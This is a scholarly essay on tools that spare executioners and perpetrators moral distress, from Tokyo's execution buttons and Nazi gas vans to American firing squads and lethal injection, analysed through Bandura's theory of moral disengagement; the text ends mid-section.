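# Technologies adopted to relieve the moral distress of people who carry out harm

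## Moral distress and how tools can reduce it

Institutions that kill, punish or refuse help need people to carry out the act, and some of those people suffer from doing it. Some institutions have adopted devices, procedures and, more recently, software that ease this suffering by separating the person from the harm. At the Tokyo Detention House, three officers in a room next to the execution chamber press three buttons at the same moment, and one of the buttons opens the trapdoor under the prisoner. To spare the officers, the authorities keep secret which button works, according to Kyodo News' *Japan's execution chamber*, a captioned photograph of the room from August 2010. Japan carried out an execution as recently as August 2026, according to ABC News' *Japan executes a man convicted of setting fire that killed 5* (2026).

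The buttons may keep an officer from learning whether he caused the death, but they affect only one moment of the work. *The Pressure of Death Row*, a nippon.com article about Japanese corrections officers, says that officers also put the noose around the prisoner's neck, take it off afterwards, wash and dress the body, lay it in the coffin and salute as it leaves the prison. A former prison officer named Sakamoto told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2018), that the guards remember the prisoners' body temperature, breathing and words, and that they received no counselling.

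### Moral distress, moral injury and moral feedback

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, writing about nurses. According to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025), he used it only for cases in which a nurse knows the right thing to do but the institution makes it nearly impossible to do. A typical case is a nurse who thinks that aggressive treatment only prolongs a dying patient's suffering but has no authority to overrule the physician. Jameton deliberately excluded moral dilemmas and moral uncertainty from the definition. He thought that talk of dilemmas softened criticism that the institution deserved.

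Many later writers found this too narrow. In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) sorted 58 papers that define the term. Twenty-five kept institutional constraints as a necessary condition, 19 added constraints inside the person, such as self-doubt or a lack of courage, and 14 did not limit the term to cases of constraint. Some empirical work also suggested a broader definition. *What is 'moral distress'?*, a review of the definitions, describes research in which health workers were distressed because they were unsure what was right. Brown and Solbakk want to keep constraint central to the definition, as a felt conflict between "I must" and "I can't", but they count the ordinary limits of human life among the constraints.

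The wide sense of moral distress is more useful for people who carry out harm. In this sense, moral distress is the suffering of a person who takes part in something he or she feels is wrong or doubts is right. An executioner can support the death penalty, be free to resign, and still feel it. The act doesn't have to be wrong, either. Brown and Solbakk point out that a false moral belief feels the same as a true one, so distress in an operator (whoever carries out or approves the harmful act) is a reason to re-examine the act, not proof that it is wrong.

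Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The term comes from Jonathan Shay, who used it in 1994 for Vietnam veterans whose leaders had betrayed them. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) extended it to what soldiers had done themselves. Writers disagree about when moral distress becomes moral injury. VanderWeele and colleagues say it does when the distress persists, while Litz and Walker (2025), in *Moral Injury*, say it does when the distress is severe, and above all when the symptoms seriously impair a person's life. Both papers separate moral injury from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which fear plays a larger part than guilt or shame, though one event can produce both.

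There is decent evidence that killing harms the killer, even when orders and law permit it. In one study of Vietnam veterans that Litz and colleagues reviewed, those who had killed in light combat had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had gone through heavy combat without killing. Other studies found the same association after controlling for combat exposure. The evidence on moral injury itself is much weaker. Litz and Walker read 86 studies closely and judged 14 of them acceptably sound, but noted that even these could not measure the symptoms of moral injury as an outcome. The 14 studies mostly examined how exposure to bad events was related to other mental health problems. The American Psychiatric Association nevertheless added moral injury to the text of its diagnostic manual in September 2025, under a category for moral, religious or spiritual problems, according to *Moral orienting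 systems*.

Moral feedback consists of signals about the harm a person is causing, and the reactions they produce, that can lead the person to hesitate, object, refuse or report. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, received a great deal of it in 1968 when he flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American soldiers were massacring its residents. He saw a frightened woman with a baby in her arms and a child clinging to her leg. He put his helicopter in the line of fire, ordered his gunner to shoot at fellow Americans if they tried to harm the family, and had the surviving villagers flown out.

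Distress is one part of moral feedback, and it can take the form of guilt or shame. In the research that Litz and colleagues summarise, guilt attaches to a particular act and tends to lead people to make amends, while shame attaches to the whole self and goes with withdrawal, anger and less empathy for others. A tool that relieved only shame might leave the motive to make amends intact, but there is no obvious way to design one.

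### Bandura's account of moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered the best-known explanation of how moral feedback fails. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), he argues that people acquire standards of right and wrong, watch their own conduct, and mostly avoid violating those standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. But the standards restrain people only when something activates them, so the same person, with the same standards, can be considerate in one setting and cruel in another. Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the mental processes by which people switch off self-condemnation while doing harm. He identifies eight such processes, which change how a person sees the act, their own part in it, its effects, or the victim.

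Three of them change how the act looks. In *moral justification*, a person sees the harm as serving a worthy end, as when a soldier regards killing as defending his country. *Euphemistic labelling* gives the act a harmless name, so bombing becomes "servicing the target" and dead civilians become "collateral damage". *Advantageous comparison* compares the act with something worse, as defenders of the American war in Vietnam did when they weighed its destruction against Communist enslavement.

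Two more mechanisms obscure who is acting. In *displacement of responsibility*, people treat the act as belonging to an authority. In his obedience experiments, Stanley Milgram ordered participants to punish another person and told them that he took full responsibility for the consequences. In *diffusion of responsibility*, the act is spread over a group, so nobody feels responsible for it. A prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas said "I wasn't the executioner"; his only task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair.

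*Disregard or distortion of consequences* means ignoring or misrepresenting the effects of one's actions. Frank Terpil, an arms dealer who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, said of the consequences, "You have to blank it off."

The last two concern the victim. *Dehumanisation* strips people of human qualities, as when Greek torturers called their victims "worms". *Attribution of blame* holds victims responsible for what happens to them. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, an encyclopedia entry that also draws on a study of execution teams, gives the example of believing that condemned prisoners brought the execution on themselves.

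A tool can trigger five of the eight fairly directly. Software that appears to make the decision invites an operator to displace responsibility onto it, and a mechanism that needs several pairs of hands diffuses responsibility among them. A wall, or a screen that shows only a status message, hides the consequences. A display that presents a person as a number or a dot makes dehumanisation easier, and the words on the display can be sanitised ones. Moral justification, advantageous comparison and blame depend more on argument, about why the harm is necessary or deserved, and an institution usually has to supply that argument by other means. (A new method does invite a flattering comparison with a crueller old one.)

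Laboratory studies had shown that people punish others more harshly when they share responsibility or when the victim has been described in degrading terms. But Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, conceded that researchers had presumed the mental process in between and had not measured it. They wrote a questionnaire with four items for each mechanism and gave it to 799 schoolchildren near Rome. The answers formed one statistical factor, not eight, so the eight mechanisms are better read as different ways to disengage than as separate traits. Moral disengagement was associated with less guilt and more aggression. Justifying the harm and vilifying the victim seemed to contribute most, but these are not the mechanisms that a button or a wall most easily enables. Aggression among schoolchildren is also very different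 from carrying out an execution, and the children had no tools that could have hidden anything from them.

### Five things a tool can do

A tool can reduce an operator's moral distress in five ways, and it can work in some of these ways without the others. Creating distance is only one of the five, though writers often attribute the whole effect to it.

1. It can increase distance. The operator acts from another room or another continent, or sets something going that does its harm later. Bandura holds that people find it easier to harm others when the act is remote from its effects in space or time, and Mary Cummings's term "moral buffer", for the psychological distance that an interface can create, belongs to the same line of thought. But distance alone conceals nothing, since a camera can carry a victim's face a very long way.

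2. It can divide the task. Each person does a part that looks harmless when taken alone, like strapping a leg. Everyone may know perfectly well what the parts add up to. What changes is where they direct their attention, which moves from the meaning of the work to the details of the job.

3. It can hide who caused the harm. This is what the Tokyo buttons do. The officers do not have different parts, because each of them makes the same movement, and any one of them may have opened the trapdoor. The arrangement leaves each officer room to believe that it was somebody else.

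4. It can hide the effects. The operator does not see or hear the suffering, or receives a figure in place of it. Bandura cites two findings here: Milgram's participants obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident, and in a study from 1970 even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they inflicted.

5. It can supply the judgment. A rule, a score or a decision-support system (software that ranks, scores or recommends options while a person formally decides) provides the answer to the question of who should be harmed. The operator may act alone and see everything, and still feel that the choice was not his. Bandura remarks that good functionaries do have a strong sense of responsibility, but towards their superiors and not for the effects of what they do. A recommendation gives such a person something to be conscientious about: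 whether he followed it properly.

Most real tools do several of these things at once, but it is useful to separate them because they remove different parts of moral feedback. An officer who does not know whether his button was live still knows that a man has died. Someone who sees no effects at all may not notice a mistake, and so cannot object to it or report it.

### Documented motives and side effects

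Tools that make killing less unpleasant were often not built for that purpose, or nobody left evidence that they were. A motive is documented when an order, a designer's account, testimony from people who took part in the decision, or an official explanation indicates that sparing operators was among the reasons for adopting a tool. Without such evidence, relief counts as a side effect noticed later, however large it is.

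Press reports on the Tokyo buttons show how small the difference can be between describing an effect and documenting a motive. Reuters' *Japan death row executions* reports that three officers press at once "so it is not clear which one is responsible". This describes the effect and hints at a purpose, but leaves open whom the uncertainty is meant to serve. Malay Mail reports that nobody tells the officers which button is live, but gives no reason. Only Kyodo News attributes the secrecy to concern for the officers. Because this is a news agency's summary of the authorities' reasons and not a document from the people who designed the room, it counts as a documented motive of moderate strength. It also applies only to the secrecy about the live button. The trapdoor and the separate room may have quite different motives.

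Institutions also wanted most of these tools for speed, cost or safety, and the test is only whether relief was among their reasons. The answer affects what one can fairly say about the institution. If its officials set out to reduce distress, they knew their staff were distressed and chose to change the tool instead of the practice. If relief was a side effect, they may never have considered what effect the distress had, and they may not notice that it has gone. The effect on the operator could be the same in both cases, so an intention to relieve distress is not evidence that the tool relieved it.

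### Less suffering or less restraint

If a tool does relieve the people who use it, the result may simply be that they suffer less. If killing under lawful orders damages people, as the studies of veterans suggest, an institution that is going to kill anyway has good reason to protect the people it orders to do it. When a death sentence is final and the officers would have carried it out regardless, giving them three buttons instead of one does not make the prisoner worse off.

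The other possible result is less restraint. In Bandura's account, discomfort helps keep people from doing harm, so an operator who no longer expects to condemn himself has one less reason to stop. Several of the experts interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* warned that moral pain may reflect intact moral functioning, and that a diagnosis can obscure the organisation's responsibility. *Moral orienting systems* cites a similar argument, that moral emotions are often valid indicators that something is wrong with an organisation. These are objections to treating distress as an illness, but they also apply to any tool that removes distress without addressing its cause.

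Both results can occur together, but each is open to doubt. The relief may not last. In Litz and colleagues' model, moral injury begins when a person becomes aware that an act violated his moral beliefs. This can happen long after the event, so a tool that hides the effects may only postpone the injury. The lost restraint may also be smaller than it looks, because shame does not necessarily make an operator careful. And distress can fade without any new tool. The guard who strapped legs told his interviewer that the executions used to come back to him at home and then would go away. He said, "And then, at last, it was just another job." Repetition had calmed him, so anyone who attributes an operator's calm to a tool first has to rule out habit.

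## From mass shootings to gas vans in the Holocaust

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, four mobile killing units called the Einsatzgruppen followed the army and shot Jews, Communist officials and other civilians. They belonged to the SS, the Nazi organisation under Heinrich Himmler that also controlled the police. Within six months the SS was supplying them with gas vans, sealed lorries in which exhaust fumes killed the people inside. Several officials involved said after the war that they had wanted to spare the men doing the shooting. Historians disagree about how much this motive influenced the choice of gas.

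### What shooting did to the shooters

*The Good Old Days*, by Klee, Dressen and Riess, collects statements by men who took part in the shootings. At Rovno, in Ukraine, a teleprinter engineer named Kiebach had orders to aim at people's heads from about ten metres. He shot about five times, felt as though he "was in a dream" and could not go on. The others laughed at him and a soldier took over his carbine, but nobody reprimanded him. Gustave Fix, who belonged to another unit, remembered that commanders had to replace many men who could no longer shoot, but that some men "could not get enough" of the executions and volunteered for them.

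Documents from 1941 show that commanders knew about the problem. In a report of 31 July, SS officers mentioned the "extreme psychological demands" of so many killings and wrote that they kept up morale by constantly reminding the men of the political necessity, which Bandura would call moral justification. In November, the lawyer Helmuth von Moltke wrote to his wife about a hospital for SS men who had broken down while killing women and children. Nestar Russell cites the letter in a 2019 book that compares the Holocaust with Milgram's obedience experiments. An army psychiatrist who treated some of the shooters estimated that about 20% of the men suffered psychological disorders, but he mostly saw those who had broken down.

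Not all of this distress was moral. Kurt Werner, who shot people in the Babi Yar ravine near Kiev, said afterwards that the "dirty work" took "nerves of steel", and Russell remarks that he seemed concerned only with his own pain. Russell thinks repugnance was more common than guilt. But shooting women and children troubled the men most, and Wilhelm Kube, the Nazi commissioner in Minsk and a committed antisemite, refused for a time to let squads shoot Jews from Germany because they came from "our cultural milieu". Revulsion at blood would not vary with the victim in this way, so some of these men probably felt, or half felt, that they were doing something wrong.

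Commanders first tried to make shooting easier for their men to bear by handing out schnapps, rotating the squads and making the victims face away. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, had several men fire at once so that none of them would have direct personal responsibility, the same principle as the Tokyo buttons. He told the Nuremberg tribunal that his men were to act on orders and "should not have to make a decision of their own", according to the transcript at PHDN (1946), a website of documents on the Holocaust. Himmler visited the men in the late summer of 1941 and told them that he and Hitler alone were responsible, Ohlendorf recalls in the same transcript.

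Shooters who stood further from their victims missed, and wounded people went into the graves alive, but those who moved closer saw and heard more. So the Germans increasingly gave the worst of the work to local auxiliaries, "to preserve the psychological equilibrium of our own people", as a member of Einsatzgruppe A put it. In August 1941, at Belaya Tserkov in Ukraine, an SS officer named August Häfner had to arrange the shooting of about 90 small children. He objected to using young German soldiers, and then to using his own men, who had small children themselves. He suggested the Ukrainian militia, and nobody objected. He remembered that the Ukrainians stood around trembling.

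### Himmler's order in Minsk

On 15 August 1941 Himmler visited Minsk and asked Arthur Nebe, the commander of Einsatzgruppe B, to shoot a hundred people so that he could watch. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he became agitated after each volley, and when two women did not die he screamed at a police sergeant not to torture them. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS and police commander in the region, told him to look at the eyes of the squad. "These men are finished for the rest of their lives," he said, and asked what kind of followers they were training: "Either neurotics or savages!" He was worried about the squad rather than the victims, because neurotics could no longer kill and savages might no longer obey.

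Bach-Zelewski told his story after the war, when he had good reason to present himself as someone who had protested. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team writes only that he "claims" to have lectured Himmler. The evidence for his own collapse is better. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reports in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986) that the chief SS doctor found him suffering from "psychic exhaustion" and hallucinations connected with the shootings. Bach-Zelewski had instigated those shootings as a commander, so giving orders instead of firing did not protect him.

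Later that day Himmler toured an asylum at Novinki and gave Nebe the order that led to the vans. Accounts of the order differ. Historian Mathias Beer's *The Development of the Gas-van in the Murdering of the Jews* relies on testimony that Himmler wanted a way to shorten the victims' suffering, because he had concluded that shooting was not the most humane method. Yad Vashem's *Murder Story of Minsk Jews at the Kolodishchi Military Barracks* describes an order to find a "more humane" way to kill the asylum's patients. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team reports both requests. Himmler does not mention the shooters in any of these versions. The evidence linking their distress to his order is Bach-Zelewski's complaint and later statements by other officials.

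Nebe also headed the criminal police in Berlin. Its technical institute had recommended carbon monoxide for the "euthanasia" programme, in which the regime murdered patients from asylums. In September 1941 he and Albert Widmann, a chemist from the institute, killed patients with explosives at Minsk and with exhaust gas at Mogilev. Only the gas worked as they intended. The Einsatzgruppen had to keep moving and could not use a fixed gas chamber, so the institute proposed a van. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS security office, gave the order, and Walter Rauff's technical department in that office commissioned the vehicles. SS officers tested one on about thirty prisoners in early November, and the first vans were in use by late November or early December.

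Beer knew of no document about the vans from before 26 March 1942, so his account of these months depends on testimony. Holocaust Controversies (2016), a blog that rebuts Holocaust denial, has since cited a report of 1 March 1942 in which Einsatzgruppe B listed four gas vans in its motor pool. The report supports the drivers' testimony about the vans but does not show why the SS wanted them.

### The men who unloaded the vans

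Rauff said after the war that the strain on the shooters had been "uppermost" in his mind, and that the vans would remove it. The vans hid the victims while they were dying, which removed part of the strain, but somebody still had to open the doors, take out the bodies and bury them.

According to the PHDN transcript, Ohlendorf told the Nuremberg tribunal that the commandos "did not willingly use the vans" because they found burying the victims "a great ordeal". The commando leaders preferred shooting. Asked why, he said they considered unloading the vans "an unnecessary mental strain" because the bodies lay in filth. The Soviet prosecutor pointed out that this made little sense if the victims had died unawares, as Ohlendorf maintained. Ohlendorf replied that he could only repeat what a doctor had told him.

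The best evidence comes from *SS Untersturmführer Dr. August Becker to SS-Obersturmbannführer Walter Rauff*, a letter published by a documentary archive. Becker, a chemist who inspected the vans for Rauff, sent it from Kiev on 16 May 1942. Much of it is about brakes and muddy roads, but Becker also reported that several commandos made their own men unload the vans, and that he had warned the commanders about the "immense psychological injuries" this could cause, "if not immediately, at least later on". The men had complained to him of headaches after each unloading. Litz and colleagues' model of moral injury also allows for delayed harm.

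Becker asked Rauff for orders to protect the men. The commanders refused to use prisoners for the unloading because they feared the prisoners would escape. Becker also complained that drivers rushed the gassing, so that the victims suffocated instead of dozing off. He claimed that since his instructions the prisoners "fall asleep peacefully" and that distorted faces were no longer seen. He had an obvious interest in reporting success, but his remark shows how much the appearance of the dead mattered once someone had to handle them.

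The letter is evidence that the gas vans shifted the distress from the men who fired to the men who opened the doors, though some men may well have done both jobs. For the commando leaders whom Ohlendorf described, this was a bad exchange. Himmler's office had to deal with users who disliked the vans because of the distress they caused, when the vans were supposed to reduce it.

### The camps and the prisoners

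In the extermination camps, the SS spared its men from unloading bodies by forcing Jewish prisoners to do it. The gas chambers at Auschwitz used a pesticide, Zyklon B, and a thick wall separated the German staff from the people dying. Russell emphasises that only the prisoners had to face what was inside. Franz Stangl, who commanded Sobibor and Treblinka, said that "most of us never saw anybody dying or dead". He admitted avoiding the barracks where the victims undressed because he could not bear to talk to people who were about to die.

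Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote that gas was used partly to spare the SS. In a passage that Lifton quotes, he explained first that shooting could not have killed the large numbers of people the SS expected, and second that it "would have placed too heavy a burden on the SS men", especially because of the women and children. He also wrote that earlier in his career, when he had less direct contact with prisoners than he had had at Dachau, his scruples about staying in the camp service "receded into the background". This is one man's account of himself, and it concerns an office job rather than a gas chamber, but it clearly describes moral feedback weakening with distance.

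Gas did not entirely free Höss from distress. He described a mother who pointed to her four children and asked him how he could bring himself to kill them. Another time, two small children would not leave their game, and even the prisoners of the Special Detachment, who had to work at the gas chambers, were reluctant to pick them up. Höss nodded to a junior officer, who carried the children in. He wrote that he had longed to vanish but could not show any emotion. When such scenes upset him, he rode his horse until the picture left his mind. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations from Berlin, told himself that he personally had nothing to do with the killing, but still reported having "no rest at night".

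The prisoners at the gas chambers had no such ways out. The historian Richard Breitman, whom Russell quotes, writes that Himmler and other leaders worried about the morale of German police but cared little about the psychological effects on the non-Germans who killed for them. They were just as indifferent to the prisoners. The SS treated distress as a problem only when it affected men whose willingness it needed, so its concern for the "burden" on those men doesn't show that fewer people suffered from the work.

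### Was relief the reason?

Most of the evidence for relief as a motive comes from the perpetrators. Wentritt, a workshop head whose testimony Beer uses, said in 1961 that his superior had told him the squads were close to nervous breakdown and needed a more humane killing method. Becker said that Rauff had given him the same explanation in December 1941. Friedrich Jeckeln, an SS general who organised some of the largest shootings, testified in 1945 that Himmler had called shooting too complicated and a bad influence on the men. All of them stood to gain by saying this, because a man who suffered from killing, or looked for a humane way to do it, makes a better impression on a court than one who wanted to kill more people.

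Even so, the testimony is hard to dismiss, because several men gave it in different proceedings over more than fifteen years. Becker also wrote about psychological injuries in 1942, when he had no court to persuade. His letter proves that officials worried about their men at the time, but not that this worry had led them to build the vans, which had already been in use for about five months when he wrote.

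The choice of victims for the vans also suggests that the SS adopted them partly to spare the shooters distress. Ohlendorf testified that his men killed men, women and children in the same way until the spring of 1942, when Himmler ordered that women and children should die only in gas vans, according to Nuremberg.media's *SS General Talks About Mass Executions of Soviet Citizens* (2021). The historian Christopher Browning describes a similar sequence in Serbia in an expert report, published online as PHDN's *Evidence for the Implementation*. The German army shot the adult Jewish men in the autumn of 1941. In the spring of 1942 the SS used a gas van to kill the women, children and old people in the Semlin camp near Belgrade, where the number of Jewish inmates fell from 5,780 in early March to 491 in late May. If the SS had wanted vans only for speed or secrecy, it would have had little reason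 to reserve them for women and children, the victims whom the shooters found hardest to kill.

But the use of gas predated the shooters' distress. The regime had begun gassing patients in January 1940, and witnesses described a unit under Herbert Lange that killed patients in a mobile gas chamber in occupied Poland at about the same time. The gas for those killings came in steel cylinders, and Widmann recalled discussing with his superior that these could not be transported across Russia, which was a practical reason for using exhaust. Experienced staff were also available. Hitler had officially stopped the euthanasia programme in August 1941, and its personnel, who included Becker, were "looking for new tasks", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Einsatzgruppen*.

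Scale mattered more as the killing went on. From December 1941 the SS ordered only larger vans, and Beer concludes that its main aim was to raise capacity. In June 1942 the security police in the occupied Baltic states and Belarus asked for another van, because three were too few for the transports of Jews arriving every week. Their telegram, which PHDN reproduces in a text by the Nuremberg prosecutors, does not mention the strain on the men. Secrecy was another aim, but the vans did not achieve it well. Becker had disguised them as caravans, but civilians still called them "death vans".

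Relieving the killers' distress is therefore a documented motive for the vans, though one among several. It helps to explain why the SS wanted to replace shooting in the autumn of 1941. The SS turned to gas because it had already been used to murder patients. The case that relief motivated the gas chambers is weaker, since Höss himself gave the number of victims as the main reason for them.

### What historians put first

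Russell gives the killers' relief a much larger role. He argues that when Nazis called a method "humane" they meant four things: the victims should not know that they were about to die, the killers should not have to touch, see or hear them, the bodies should show no injuries, and death should be instant. A shot in the neck killed faster than any gas, so shooting would have been a strong candidate if the choice had depended on the victims' pain. Russell thinks the Nazis chose Zyklon B mainly because the Germans did not have to touch or see the dying, and barely had to hear them.

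Russell also points to deceptions that seem to have taken more effort than they saved. At the Stutthof camp in 1944, an SS man put on a railway uniform and blew a whistle to persuade twenty or thirty Jewish women that a gas chamber in a railway car was a train to a darning shop. Force would have been quicker, so he infers that the SS wanted to avoid the victims' terror. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because people who suspect nothing are also easier to control, and Becker had insisted on avoiding "restless" victims for practical reasons.

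Other historians start from the decision to kill. Browning's report treats gassing as part of a programme to murder all the Jews of Europe, which he sees taking shape by late October 1941. That month an official of the euthanasia programme offered to help build "gassing apparatuses" in Riga to kill German Jews who could not work. On this account, the regime needed a way to kill people from a whole continent, and the distress of a few thousand shooters was secondary. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton emphasises ideology and what he calls "medicalized killing", in which gas counted as a kind of surgical technique.

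Daniel Goldhagen challenges the picture of reluctant killers more directly. He argues that they acted "from conviction" and with willing assent, not from fear of punishment. Fix's comrades who volunteered for executions fit his view, and so does the leniency shown to Kiebach. But a man can be convinced that a killing is necessary and still find it unbearable to carry out, which is roughly how the SS leadership described its own men.

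### Whether the strain limited the killing

Russell concludes that without the "improvements" of men like Höss, more gruesome methods would probably have provoked defiance in the ranks, and there would have been far fewer victims. The murder of asylum patients partly supports this. Patients often panicked and would not follow instructions, so shooting them was especially hard on the squads. After Einsatzgruppe A had shot 748 patients in Lithuania, the army asked it to do the same at another institution. The Einsatzgruppe's commander refused and told Himmler that the army should do such dirty work itself. In October 1941 Himmler decided to send Lange's unit and its gassing vehicles to Novgorod to kill the patients of three hospitals. In this case, the shooters' distress had delayed some killings, and gas offered a way to avoid that distress.

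Other cases suggest that the restraint was weak. Russell notes that an SS cavalry brigade would not carry out Himmler's order to shoot women and children in the Pripet marshes in the summer of 1941, but its men still herded them into the swamps. Häfner's objections did not save the children at Belaya Tserkov. At Babi Yar, German units shot 33,771 Jews in two days, before any of the units had a gas van. Shooting remained the most common way of killing Jews in most of the territory Germany occupied after June 1941, according to Browning's evidence at HDOT, a website on Holocaust denial, and it continued until the Germans withdrew in 1944. Russell himself estimates that about a quarter of all Jewish victims died this way.

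Nazi leaders also tried to relieve distress without technology. In October 1943 Himmler told senior SS officers that most of them knew what it meant to see a thousand corpses lying side by side, and that enduring this while keeping their integrity had "made us hard". An officer who accepted this could take his revulsion at what he was doing as proof of his strength of character.

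## Execution machines and the remote-controlled firing squad

Executioners in the United States kill one prisoner at a time, following a written procedure after years of court review. They do not decide who should die, and many support the death penalty, but some still find the work hard to bear. Prison systems have used several devices that keep executioners from knowing whether they caused the death, or from seeing how the prisoner died. Idaho recently tried to go further, with firing-squad rifles operated by remote control.

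### What distresses execution staff

Much of the strain comes from knowing the prisoner. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* quotes a member of an execution team who said, "Getting to know them makes it tough." In 2005 Missouri moved its execution chamber to a prison 15 miles from death row, partly because executing people they had known for years was hurting the morale of death row staff, according to *Hidden Casualties* by the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that tracks capital punishment. The move put more distance between the officers and the killing without using a machine.

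The technology did not make corrections officers indifferent. In 2024, 72 of them asked Missouri's governor to spare a prisoner named Brian Dorsey. They wrote that they believed in law and order but agreed that death was the wrong punishment for him. The governor disregarded them, and the state executed Dorsey. The letter is a clear case of moral feedback because people who supported the system objected to one of its decisions. They had no power to change that decision.

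### Blank rounds and a random circuit

On 5 December 2026 the American army shot Nidal Hasan, a former army psychiatrist who had killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. It was the army's first execution by firing squad since 1945. The squad consisted of four soldiers with live rounds, nine with blanks and one officer in charge, all of them volunteers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026).

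A blank is a cartridge with powder but no bullet. As with the Tokyo buttons, a soldier who hasn't been told how his rifle was loaded knows that the man is dead but not whether his own rifle fired a bullet. At Fort Hood, each soldier could put the chance that it had at 4 in 13, or about 31%. In the squad of five that Utah has traditionally used, with a single blank, the chance is 80%. Each soldier at Fort Hood therefore had good reason to think he had fired only a blank, while a shooter in Utah has just some room for doubt.

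Gray (2026), in *How does the US Army carry out a firing Squad Execution?*, describes such procedures as designed to limit individual responsibility for the fatal shot. This is a journalist's explanation, not an official one, but it is hard to think of another, since blanks do not make the death faster or more certain.

The method is weak because a blank has less recoil than a live round, so an experienced shooter can often tell the difference. At Fort Hood the rifles rested on a high table, which may have made the recoil harder to judge, though a table also helps people aim. Perhaps the doubt doesn't have to be very convincing, because a soldier who would rather not know can choose not to think about the recoil he felt.

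Other arrangements at Fort Hood hid the prisoner more than the shooter. Phil Stewart, a Reuters reporter who witnessed the execution, describes them in AsiaOne's *The execution of Nidal Hasan* (2026). Hasan wore a mask over his mouth, which prevented any last words, and later a black hood. Straps held him to the chair from his chest to his ankles. Stewart looked for blood on the burgundy jumpsuit, saw none, and wrote "BLOOD???" on his pad. He thought the body had not moved, but the other media witness, Lucas Tomlinson of Fox News, saw it move slightly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military conducts first firing squad execution since WWII*. The soldiers stood only 10 to 15 feet from Hasan and may have seen more than either reporter. *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad* (Slayton, 2026) reports that soldiers also filmed the execution from several angles. Members of the squad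 may therefore later see details they missed.

In the 1980s Fred Leuchter, a maker of execution equipment from Massachusetts, built a machine that created the same kind of doubt electronically. Missouri first used it in 1989, and Stephen Trombley describes it in *The Execution Protocol* (1993). The machine injected the drugs by itself once it had a signal. Two executioners pressed their buttons together, a circuit chose at random which of the two was in control, and the machine kept no record of the choice. (Leuchter had no engineering qualification, and in 1988 he wrote a notorious report denying that Auschwitz had gas chambers.)

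Each executioner therefore had a 50% chance of having started the injection, which is higher than the chance for a soldier at Fort Hood. But Leuchter's circuit hid the answer better, because nobody could ever learn which button had worked, while the person who loads a firing squad's rifles could remember which ones held bullets. The machine also spared the two executioners from pushing the drugs in by hand over several minutes, though that part of the design may have been meant for reliability. The injection would have worked just as well with one button, so the purpose of the random choice must have been to protect the operators from knowing who had started the injection or from blame.

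Blanks and random circuits help only a person whose distress depends on having caused the death. Both of Leuchter's executioners pressed a button intending a man to die, and both would have pressed it without the random circuit. Someone who believes it is wrong to agree to take part gets no relief from a 50% chance of not having caused the death.

### The wall and the paralysing drug

Many lethal injection teams work in a separate room and send the drugs through the wall in long tubes. The wall protects the executioners' identities by hiding them from the prisoner and the witnesses. Depending on the windows and the lighting, it may also keep the executioners from seeing the prisoner's face or the place where the needle enters his arm.

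Executioners need to know what is happening to the prisoner, even if they do not need to know who fired the live round. A needle can slip out of a vein, and a prisoner who should be unconscious can move. In *Morales v. Tilton* (2006), a federal judge in California found that the lighting at San Quentin was too dim, and the execution team too far away, for the team to notice unexpected movements, let alone tell whether the prisoner was conscious. Outsiders also lose sight of the procedure. The Idaho Statesman's *Idaho plans for firing squad executions* reports that three news organisations, including the Statesman, sued Idaho's prison system for better access to the room where staff prepare and administer the drugs, and that a federal court barred executions in the state.

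The paralysing drug conceals more than the wall does, and from everyone. For decades the usual American procedure used three drugs. The first was an anaesthetic. The second, commonly pancuronium bromide, paralysed the muscles, including those used for breathing. The third, potassium chloride, stopped the heart. If the anaesthetic works, the prisoner does not feel the other two drugs. If it fails, he may feel himself suffocating, and then the burning of the potassium, while he lies still with a calm face. Even staff who watch closely cannot tell from his appearance whether the anaesthetic has worked.

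Koniaris and colleagues (2005, *The Lancet*) tried to find out how often the anaesthetic fails by examining blood tests taken after death from 49 executed prisoners. In 43 of them the concentration of the anaesthetic was lower than surgery requires, and in 21 it was consistent with awareness. Critics replied that the concentration in the blood can fall after death, so samples taken hours later may make the dose look smaller than it was. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the paralytic drug kept prisoners from moving or crying out, which would have been the most direct evidence of awareness.

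There is less evidence that anyone chose the paralytic to spare staff. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the Supreme Court let Kentucky keep it, and Chief Justice John Roberts accepted two reasons for using it: it hastens death by stopping breathing, and it preserves the dignity of the procedure by preventing convulsions that onlookers could mistake for signs of consciousness or distress. The second reason concerns how the execution looks, which matters to staff as well as witnesses, but Roberts did not mention relief for executioners, so it is safer to treat their relief as a side effect. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, objected that the drug masks outward signs of suffering and noted that Kentucky did not allow its use to put down animals.

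### What Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo measured

Execution staff can also protect themselves by how they think about the work. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) examines this in prisons in three Southern states. The researchers questioned nearly 250 staff, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2025). They divided the staff into three groups: execution teams, who carried out the killing; support teams, who comforted the prisoner and the victims' families; and guards who had no part in executions.

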